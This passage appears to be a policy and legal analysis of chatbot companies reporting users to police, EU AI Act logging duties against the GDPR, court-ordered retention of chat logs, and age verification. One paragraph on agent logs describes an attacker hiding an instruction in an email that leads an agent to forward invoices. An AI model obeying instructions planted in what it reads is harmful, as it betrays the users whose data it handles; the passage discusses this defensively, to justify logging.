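A therapist knows the patient and can ask what he meant, see him again next week and compare him with other patients she has treated. An AI company has only text from a stranger, who may be writing a novel. If a duty to report depends on what the company knows, the company also has a reason not to find out. It could reduce its risk of being sued by switching off its monitor or selling more contracts with zero data retention.

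In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist makes a broader objection. He points out that technology companies handle almost everything people write, including emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage. If a chatbot company must report what its users write privately, the same standard would presumably apply to all of it. A chatbot, unlike a cloud folder, replies and may help with a user's plan, but this is a reason to control what the chatbot says rather than to report the user. Geist regards these as very different kinds of regulation.

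A duty as narrow as California's might not have covered Van Rootselaar unless her messages identified a victim. If the duty extended to violent scenarios without a named victim, it would also cover many people who write about violence for other reasons.

### What companies tell their users

A company's public documents are the only way for users to learn when it might report them. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 such documents from six American companies and compared them with eight criteria for when a referral to the police is justified. They derived most of the criteria from the emergency exception, HIPAA and California's rules for therapists.

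The first three of the eight criteria are whether the danger is serious, whether it is imminent, and whether its target is identifiable. The fourth requires a person to decide whether to report, based on facts in the conversation, and the company to have published which facts count. Under the fifth and sixth, the report must go to a suitable recipient and contain only what is necessary. The seventh is a limit on later punishment, which only the state can provide, so the study doesn't assess companies on it. The eighth requires notice of the rules in advance and of the referral once the danger has passed.

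This scheme always requires a risk of serious harm. A company could refer a user to the police even if the harm is not imminent or has no identifiable target, provided that the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a person has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. The company must have published this exception beforehand.

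| Company | Risks that can lead to a report | Does a person decide? | Does it name the authorities as a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, and crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | Not stated | Yes |
| Meta | Emergencies, and also fraud and harm to rights or property | Not stated | Yes |
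| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Not stated | Yes |
| xAI | Threats to personal safety, rights or property | Not stated | No |
| Google | Threats to safety, rights or property | Not stated | No |

OpenAI does best of the six companies and is the only one that limits police referrals to risks to other people. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Only Microsoft promises to limit how much information it hands over. None of the six requires an identifiable target for a referral, discloses the specific facts that decide one, or promises to tell users afterwards.

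OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to dangers to life or physical safety, but its privacy policy still allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property. OpenAI's good result depends on Cheon and colleagues' decision to give priority to the safety notice because it deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy prevails instead, no company has limited referrals in this way. OpenAI could settle this by adding one sentence to its privacy policy.

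The three evaluators all co-wrote the study. They made 48 judgments, eight for each company, and were unanimous on 41. The seven disagreements concerned how serious the harm must be, how much information the company hands over and how well it informs users in advance. The evaluators wrote the criteria together, so their high agreement shows that they applied them consistently but not that they chose the right ones.

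The study also covers only what companies publish, not what they do. Anthropic doesn't promise in its documents that a person will review a case before a referral, but in the Florida case its staff did review the woman's messages. Another company might have an excellent policy and ignore it under pressure, and outsiders couldn't tell from the documents.

### One dangerous user in a million

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million is planning violence, which makes 1,200 people. A monitor catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. (These figures are invented, and a real monitor would probably do worse.)

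The monitor flags 1,188 of the 1,200 dangerous users. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 1,199,998,800 users, which is about 1.2 million people. A company that reported every flagged user to the police would therefore report about 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous one.

Human reviewers have to close this gap. At ten minutes per case, reading 1.2 million cases takes 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 110 people. A large company can afford that, so the difficulty is accuracy. If reviewers recognised 90 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the innocent ones, an impressive result for people working only from text, they would refer 1,069 dangerous users and about 12,000 innocent ones to the police. Roughly 1 report in 12 would concern a dangerous user.

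For half the reports to be right, the reviewers would have to clear more than 99.9 percent of the innocent users while still recognising 90 percent of the dangerous ones. The innocent users they review are those whose messages looked harmful to the monitor, such as people writing thrillers, making jokes, describing revenge fantasies or going through severe distress.

The reviewers can demand more evidence, such as a named target or a date. This would protect most of the novelists but miss some real attackers, possibly including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's more flexible criteria should catch more people like her, but also lead to more reports about people who would never have done anything.

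The harm a false report does depends on how the police respond. They can check whether someone owns a gun or has a record of violence, which the company can't. Eleven wrong reports for each right one may be tolerable if a quiet check ends the matter, but not if each report brings armed officers to the door. Large numbers of reports also use up police time. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material, which documented poor reports and overloaded police.

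### Canada's Bill C-34

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers threatened to set rules. Solomon complained that OpenAI had not presented "substantial new safety protocols", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser expected the company to change or face regulation, Geist reports. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in the House of Commons, according to rdnewsNOW (2026). The Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws deal with harm after it happens and that very little requires online services to prevent it.

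The bill would not require chatbot companies to tell the police about anyone planning violence. Under the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada, a new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines must cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is low, because it doesn't mention imminence and because reasonable suspicion in Canadian law requires only a possibility, not a probability. The reviewers' list in the example, where 1 user in 12 is dangerous, might well meet it. The Commission could recommend a stricter standard for actual reports.

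Larger chatbot services would also have to submit a digital safety plan. It must describe the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and state how often it notified them, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances. The company must publish the plan, but leave out the circumstances and anything else about notifications that could prejudice an investigation. The plan must not contain personal information.

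The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content, though regulations could make them use technology to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. The Commission must consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner on the police guidelines, and if it rejects the Privacy Commissioner's advice, it must tell him why. Within three years of the relevant section taking effect, the minister must start a review that recommends whether to make reporting compulsory.

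A separate clause may offer a quicker route to compulsory reports. It lets the Commission make regulations on how chatbot companies deal with users who express an intention to kill or injure someone. Read by itself, the clause could let the Commission require companies to tell the police. The planned review suggests that the drafters did not intend this, since it would be odd to study whether to create a duty that the Commission could already impose. Parliament could remove the doubt by excluding police reports from the clause. As drafted, the Commission's specific duty to consult the Privacy Commissioner doesn't cover these regulations.

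The bill is fairly close to what Geist asked for in February. He wanted companies to disclose their standards and publish yearly totals of their reports, and thought the government should develop uniform requirements only if those standards proved too strict. CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, wants reporting duties to cover only serious harms, such as child exploitation, and only material that companies come across in the ordinary course of business. CIPPIC (2026) welcomed the absence of a duty to search, but warned that the reporting rules could become a monitoring duty in practice. Giansante's argument for enforceable duties appeared on the clinic's website as her personal opinion.

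Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, does not oppose disclosure. In March he said that Canadians need protection from imminent harms, but with "appropriate thresholds" and in a way that protects privacy, according to Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, was more concerned with what the chatbot had done, and asked whether it had manipulated the shooter or planted an idea. Ann Cavoukian, a former commissioner in Ontario, said that governments that can demand personal information will always find a reason they need it. Taylor Owen, who advises the government on online safety, replied in effect that companies already monitor these conversations under terms known only to them.

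The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived being shot in the head and neck, sued OpenAI in March for failing to act on what it knew. They also allege that the company did nothing to verify users' ages and let ChatGPT provide something like psychological treatment to the shooter. No court has ruled on these claims. If a court finds that OpenAI should have warned someone, the ruling could create a Canadian equivalent of the *Tarasoff* duty before Parliament decides whether to create one.

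AI safety advocates cautiously welcomed the bill. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose effect depends on the details, in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). rdnewsNOW reported that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wanted more done about chatbots that flatter and agree with their users. Addressing this behavior might prevent some violence without anyone reading users' chats.

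By 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge before the committee and said he was open to amendments. The government has a majority, so he can largely decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, so the police provisions may pass with little change.

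### Would people stop asking for help?

Many people tell chatbots things they would tell a diary or a friend. A security executive quoted by Global News said that more than one in seven North American teenagers get mental health advice from a chatbot every week. If users believe that sharing a dark thought could get them reported to the police, some may keep it to themselves. This would be bad for them, and it could also make violence more likely if a conversation would have calmed them down or led them to a professional.

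There is little direct evidence of how surveillance affects chatbot users, so Cheon and colleagues rely on studies of government surveillance. These show that people change what they read and look up when they think the state is watching. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and people searched less for terms they thought might interest the government. The effect may be weaker for people in crisis, who may be less calculating or may not know that chatbot conversations can be referred to the police.

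Research on therapy is more directly relevant. Another study that Cheon and colleagues cite found that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted *Tarasoff* rules and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have avoided treatment or said less, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so one such estimate can't settle whether a duty to report saves lives, but it is a reason not to assume that it does.

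Some warnings about Bill C-34 exaggerate the risk. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* suggests that users' conversations could end up with the RCMP because of the clause on crisis services. That clause requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can interact with a human being. It doesn't require the company to send the conversation to anyone. But a frightened user is unlikely to read the clause, and newspaper stories about arrests may influence people more than the law does.

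Treating suicide separately from violence would probably avoid much of the harm. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending people at risk of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services instead of the police, and the police guidelines under Bill C-34 would cover only risks to others. OpenAI made the same distinction in 2025. The other five companies' documents don't rule out reporting a suicidal user to the police, so users can't find out in advance whether confiding in one of those companies' chatbots would get them reported.

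## Keeping logs when data protection law favours deletion

Privacy law pushes companies to delete old records, including the chats of users they have banned. But the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores job or loan applications. The AI Act and the GDPR are mostly compatible, though a few conflicts remain.

### What the AI Act requires

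The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying when the system may have become risky or has changed substantially, the provider's monitoring after the sale, and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation.

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. If a bank runs a vendor's scoring software on its own servers, only the bank has logs to keep. If the vendor runs the software as an online service, both may end up with a copy, so it is worth agreeing in the contract that only one of them will store the logs.

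Under Article 18 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, providers must keep technical documentation, quality management records and certificates for ten years after the system goes on the market. This period does not apply to logs. The documents it covers describe the system and normally contain little about the people the system assessed.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The European Parliament and Council also exempted systems already in use by those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A bank that introduces a scoring model before December 2027 and never significantly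 redesigns it may therefore never have to keep logs under the Act.

### Most systems need not log their input data

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. These systems must be able to record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. If a camera scans 10,000 faces and matches three, the system must be able to record input data only for those three.

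Some compliance guides wrongly apply this list to every high-risk system. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, presents the four items as general minimum requirements, while the German engineering association VDE correctly limits them to biometric identification. A company that stores every applicant's data because it wrongly believes the AI Act requires this may be breaching the GDPR's data minimisation rule.

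Other companies may still log inputs if they have a reason. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, links input logs to the first purpose in Article 12, because the logs help identify which inputs made a system misbehave. The company has to make that case for each kind of data it logs.

### Why the two laws mostly agree

Data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act as a whole, and explicitly over its retention rules. Logs must be kept for at least six months unless provided otherwise in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data".

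Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure only in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. The company can refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or for legal claims. People also have no right to object to processing based on a legal obligation. Once the logging duties apply, a deployer can therefore usually keep a properly designed log for six months, even if someone whose data it contains asks for deletion.

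The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) take a similar approach to the Digital Services Act. They accept that the Act's duty to protect children online can be a legal basis for processing personal data. But the platform must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and the duty alone doesn't justify permanently storing its estimates of users' ages. By analogy, the duty to keep logs would justify keeping the entries that Article 12's purposes require, but not everything the software records.

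It is less clear when data protection law would shorten the six-month minimum. If the GDPR's storage limitation principle always took priority, the minimum would have no effect. A more sensible reading is that specific deletion rules override it. The AI Act contains one such rule, for police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect. If a court or other authority refuses to authorise the search, the police must stop it and delete the linked personal data (European Commission, *Article 26*).

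The AI Act's logging duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so companies that keep logs before then can't use it as their legal basis. Unless another law requires the logs, a private company will usually need to rely on legitimate interests, so people can object to the logging. The same applies to older systems that stay exempt after that date.

### A bank's credit-scoring log

Suppose a German bank starts using a rented scoring system in January 2028. A woman applies online for a €10,000 loan and explains that she needs it because of her divorce and cancer treatment. The system gives her 540 points, below the cut-off of 600, and a loan officer confirms the rejection.

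Article 26(6) requires banks to keep the logs with the records they already hold under financial services law, but it is unclear whether the six-month minimum still applies. Under German banking law, banks must keep records for at least five years if their supervisor needs them. Suppose the bank's lawyers conclude that this rule covers the score and the decision, and that six months is enough for the rest of the log. The loan application is in a separate file with its own retention period.

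| Item | How the log records it | Who can see it | When the bank deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and software version | In full | Technical staff | After five years |
| Applicant's name and address | As a code | Two named employees hold the key | After five years, with the key |
| Income, debts and time in current job | As the values the model received | Staff investigating an error | After six months |
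| Maintenance paid by her ex-husband | As an amount, without his name | Staff investigating an error | After six months |
| Her reasons for wanting the loan | Not at all, because the model doesn't use them | Nobody | Nothing to delete |
| Score, cut-off and main factors | In full | Investigators and staff who answer applicants | After five years |
| Loan officer's identity | As a staff code | Investigators, but not the officer's manager | After six months |
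| Loan officer's decision | As the outcome and the reason for any override | Investigators and staff who answer applicants | After five years |

The log repeats some figures from the loan file, but the bank has a reason to keep both. If a software error added a zero to the woman's debts, the loan file would show the correct figure and only the log would show what the model received. Replacing her name with a code limits the damage if the log leaks, but the GDPR still applies to the log.

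In April, three months after applying, the woman asks the bank to delete everything it has about her. The bank normally has a month to respond. It should delete any data that it isn't required to keep by law or for a legal claim, such as a marketing profile and probably her remark about cancer treatment. It can refuse to delete the log entries, but it must tell her why and explain that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. In July it deletes the detailed inputs without waiting for another request, but it keeps the score and the decision until 2033.

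She might later regret asking, because the log is some of the best evidence available if she comes to suspect that the bank discriminated against her. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, she can require the bank to keep data that it would otherwise delete if she needs them for a legal claim. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract, the EU Court of Justice also held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated credit assessment actually used their data, which a company would struggle to give if it had deleted its logs.

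### Where the conflict is real

If the model does read the woman's explanation of why she needs the loan, the log will contain health data, and a legal obligation to keep logs does not by itself lift the ban in Article 9. Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for bias tests, but the Act has no similar exception for logs. The bank could argue that the logging duty serves a substantial public interest, but that duty has none of the safeguards in Article 4a. Because data protection law takes precedence over the retention rule, the bank should probably remove the sentence about cancer and keep the rest of the entry. It would need software to find such sentences, and the software will miss some. It is safer to stop the model from reading free text, but a chatbot that interviews job applicants has to read it.

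The European Parliament's *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* argues that companies can't selectively erase stored prompts without compromising the system's integrity, and calls this a problem of implementation rather than missing law. This is true of many current logs, which link each entry to the previous one with a digital fingerprint to prevent tampering, so deleting one entry breaks the chain. But a company can avoid the problem if it designs the log from the start to store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, or to encrypt each person's text with a different key and destroy that key on request. The study's argument is more convincing for personal data that a model has absorbed during training, because there is no separate entry to delete.

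Keeping logs for longer than six months is another difficulty. Suppose a software update in January makes the bank's system misread foreign addresses, and the bank discovers this in September. It has already deleted the inputs from January and February, so it can't easily tell which of the people it rejected then were victims of the error. The Act allows a longer period if it is "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, but this is too vague to be a reliable legal basis for keeping detailed records for years, so the bank would need to justify the extra time itself. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA for keeping information about people's discharge from debt for three years, when the public insolvency register published it for only six months.

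Keeping fewer details for longer is a reasonable compromise. With the software version and the score, the bank could at least find everyone the faulty version rejected, then recalculate their scores from any loan files that still exist.

The woman's ex-husband has rights too, although he probably doesn't know that he appears in the log. Leaving out his name protects him but makes it harder for the bank to find his data if he asks about it. Under the GDPR, a company need not collect extra information just to identify someone who makes a request, but it must consider any that the person supplies.

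### Official guidance and logging standards

In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on the GDPR and the AI Act later in the year. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reported in June that a draft could appear soon. An EDPB legal officer had told a conference that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Logging was not on the list, though it could come under accountability. Neither body appears to have published a draft by early December.

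The Commission must also issue separate guidelines on the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the list of provisions they address, so they should cover the deployer's duty to keep logs. The list does not include Article 19, which sets the equivalent duty for providers.

Technical standards could settle more of the detail. A company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the Commission under the AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two draft standards deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, defines how AI systems should log events and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), also addresses security and privacy. The European one went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that neither was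 final. CEN-CENELEC lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard, which would leave companies less than six months to adapt before the first duties begin.

Following these standards would not create a presumption of compliance with the GDPR, so a bank could keep logs that fully meet the AI Act's requirements and still retain more personal data than the GDPR allows.

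### What an agent's log picks up

An AI agent carries out tasks by using other software, so its log can contain much more than a score. Suppose an employee asks an office agent to find a date for a meeting with a supplier. The agent reads 40 emails, opens two calendars and writes to the supplier. One email mentions a colleague's operation. If the log records everything the agent read, it contains health data about someone who has never used the agent.

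The log also contains data copied from systems that have their own deletion rules. If the personnel department deletes a file on schedule, the agent's log may still contain part of it. An employee who asks for an old complaint to be erased will expect the company to search the log too.

A company has a good safety reason to record what its AI agent reads. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, such as an order to forward invoices to another address, and the agent may obey them. An investigator who sees only that the agent forwarded the invoices won't know why. The company could log a reference to each email and its digital fingerprint, and leave the text in the mailbox. This avoids a second copy and would show whether anybody had changed the email, but the evidence is lost if someone deletes the email. The company could also keep the full text for a few days and only the references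 after that, which suits attacks it notices quickly.

The legal case for keeping an agent's logs can also be weaker than for the bank's. An agent that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system under the AI Act, but an ordinary office assistant usually isn't, so the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the assistant's logs. The employer then needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interests, to keep a log that may hold more private information than the bank's.

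*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes that logs of high-risk work shared between people and AI should also record how the two interact. It argues that inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. If an agent deleted a customer's account, such a record might show whether an employee had approved the deletion or merely failed to notice a warning, but it would also show in detail how that employee works.

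### The staff in the log

The bank's log raises the same problem. Suppose one loan officer accepted all 200 of the system's recommendations in a month, spending about five seconds on each. The bank needs to know this, because the AI Act requires competent human oversight and nobody can check a loan application in five seconds. But a manager could also use the log to rank loan officers by speed. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, the bank can't simply reuse a safety log this way. Withholding the staff codes from managers makes such reuse less likely.

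Applicants may also want to know who handled their data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, an employee who was also a customer asked who had looked up his account. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why colleagues had consulted his data, but not normally who they were. He could get their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the bank had to take the colleagues' rights into account. The woman who was refused a loan would probably get a similar answer.

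Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must inform the workers' representatives and the workers who "will be subject to" it. This arguably doesn't cover a loan officer who operates a scoring system, since the system scores applicants. The AI Act lets countries give workers more protection, under a provision that appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

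In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A log with staff codes would almost certainly be covered, so the bank's council could negotiate who may read it, for how long and for what purpose. But the agreement can't override the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in December 2024 that workplace agreements must respect the GDPR's main principles and that courts can fully review those agreements.

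In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, although the works council had not consented. This was largely because the employees used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. Company accounts with logs open to the employer would have been safer in many ways, since the employer could have investigated a leak or an error, but they would probably have required the council's consent.

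The European Court of Human Rights also limits employers who read their employees' messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it ruled in favour of a man whose employer had dismissed him after reading private messages he sent from a work account. The Romanian courts had failed to check, among other things, whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring went. An employer that stores an agent's conversations should therefore at least explain clearly what it records and who may read it. American employers have more freedom, because federal wiretap law generally lets them monitor work systems with employees' consent. New York requires employers that monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice.

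### When a court wants the logs

Anything a company stores may also become evidence. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, feared that deleted chats would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days.

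The order covered consumers' chats and most business use of OpenAI's models through its API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. If a user deleted a conversation about an illness, OpenAI still had to store it. One user tried to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Judge Wang denied his request. She later approved an agreement that, from 26 September 2025, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve most new chats, though the company still had to keep what it had already saved.

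For European users' chats, the American order did not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, but OpenAI could rely on the exception for legal claims. This exception fits chats that reproduce newspaper articles well, but it is a poor fit for millions of people's chats about other things. The publishers replied that once chats were deleted, nobody could tell which ones were relevant to the case.

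A second dispute was over who could read the chats. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026. The judges reasoned that even chats without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they showed what people used ChatGPT for.

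The court relied on three protections. The sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order limited who could see the chats and how they could use them. These measures reduce the risk considerably, but they don't make the chats anonymous, because the details people write about can still identify them.

Most of the sample probably didn't depend on the preservation order. The sample ended six months before the order began, so it must have come largely from chats that OpenAI already kept because their users had never deleted them. Neither order covered customers with zero data retention, which gave businesses another reason to object when Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in 2026.

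## Identity checks and unequal errors in monitoring

Some safety rules depend on who the user is. A provider may have to keep children away from certain features, stop banned users from returning, or limit a dangerous capability to people it has vetted. Each of these requires data the provider might not otherwise collect. By contrast, a bank can log a code instead of an applicant's name, and a classifier can scan a chat without being given the writer's identity.

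| Purpose | Data the provider needs | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting children | Date of birth, behaviour, a selfie or an identity document | Children's privacy law and rules on biometric data |
| Keeping out banned users | Email address, phone number, payment or device details | Storage limitation, and European consent rules for reading data from devices |
| Restricting dangerous capabilities | Identity, employer, purpose and sometimes citizenship | Data minimisation, and laws against citizenship and national-origin discrimination |

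### Three ways to check age

Asking for a date of birth collects the least data, but a child can type any year. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account that gave their age as 18 or over.

A provider can also guess age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced such a system for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It moves accounts that seem to belong to minors into a version with extra protections, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. Predicting age this way requires little new data, but it uses people's conversations for a new purpose.

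In early 2026, ChatGPT's age-detection system mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Sherwood News. It also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, but gives no error rate.

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are minors. A system with the reported error rate would treat 120 of them as adults. If it also mistook 5 percent of the 9,000 adults for minors (an invented figure), it would put 450 adults in the teen version, where they would make up about a third of the users. The provider could catch more minors by lowering the threshold for classifying a user as a minor, but more adults would have to prove their age.

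ChatGPT users verify their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Matching a selfie to an ID should be the most accurate method, but adults without an accepted document can't use it. A selfie alone is much less precise. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST found that the best software it tested misjudged people's ages in visa photographs by about three years on average, which is too large an error to reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The errors were nearly always larger for women than for men.

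Matching a face to an ID also uses biometric data, so Article 9 of the GDPR and Illinois's biometric law can apply. A European provider would probably need explicit consent. It can more easily argue that users consent freely if those who refuse can still use the teen version, as OpenAI generally allows.

### Checking a child's age without a parent's consent

The American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires certain online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A company may need a selfie to find out that a user is under 13, but it must have a parent's consent before collecting that selfie. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this problem more explicit by adding biometric identifiers, such as facial templates, to the personal information its COPPA rule covers.

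Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) reports that FTC leaders acknowledged the tension and, on 25 February, took a first step towards resolving it. In a policy statement, the FTC (2026) promised not to enforce the COPPA rule against certain services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age. The law firm Reed Smith says that, to qualify, a company must use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly, secure it, tell users about it, share it only with vetted contractors, and take steps to ensure that the method is reasonably accurate. It must also comply with the rest of the COPPA rule.

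The FTC's statement is a promise about enforcement and does not change COPPA. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that the statement lasts until the FTC amends its rule or withdraws the statement. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, and the statement doesn't bind them. The statement fits a selfie better than it fits prediction from behaviour, because a chatbot company collects conversations mainly to answer them.

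COPPA also gives general-audience services a reason not to check users' ages, because it applies to them only when they actually know that a user is under 13. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that chatbot companies still need some form of age assurance, particularly if they plan to offer erotica to adults.

The GDPR has no equivalent ban, so a European provider can check ages without a parent's consent if it has a legal basis and the check is proportionate. In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board advised companies to choose the least intrusive effective method and not to use age checks to identify or track people. The Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

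In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines under that Act which rejected self-declaration as a reliable way to check age. It also released the design of a phone app that proves a user is over 18. The app's issuer checks the user's identity once, and a website then receives only a yes or no. This avoids most of the circular problem because the website never handles the ID. A child with a parent's unlocked phone could still get through. The guidelines cover only online platforms, which probably excludes a standalone chatbot.

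### The dispute over chatbot bills

Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, covers both age assurance and limits on collecting or sharing data, so companies subject to it would face the conflict within a single law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes several such bills. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to a federal bill as a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers get access to AI. EFF's privacy objection is clearest in its opposition to the GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025 that would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Companies would have to check adults in order to find the minors, and people would have to attach an identity to conversations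 about their health or politics. The objection is strong if users must upload an ID to the chatbot company or its contractor. An app that reports only whether a user is old enough would weaken it, though users would still have to trust whoever issues the app.

EPIC has taken a different position on at least one bill, New Jersey's A5607. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* links to a Reclaim the Net article with that headline, but EPIC supports the bill, arguing that chatbot companies need strong liability because they won't voluntarily put safety before profit. Liability can still affect privacy, since a company that can be sued for harming users has a reason to collect evidence of their ages.

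### Recognising a banned user

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account but did not notice her second. To recognise someone who returns, a provider has to keep some information about them after closing the account, such as a phone number, payment card or device details. It can store a scrambled version of the phone number and compare new sign-ups with it, but the GDPR still applies because scrambling only pseudonymises the number.

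A banned European user can ask the provider to delete the record, but the provider can probably refuse while it still needs the record to enforce the ban. Even so, the GDPR's storage limitation principle makes a lifelong ban for a minor offence hard to justify. Collecting device details is a separate problem because the ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent to read information from someone's phone or computer, unless this is strictly necessary for a service they asked for, and a banned user is unlikely to consent.

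Checking IDs would catch more banned users who open new accounts than checking phone numbers would, but the arrangement that protects privacy in age checks makes this harder. If Persona deletes the ID within a week and passes on only a date of birth, OpenAI can't tell whether the adult opening a new account is one it banned last month. Persona could return a code that stays the same for each person, but then it would have to keep a lasting record of everyone it had checked.

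### The export order of June 2026

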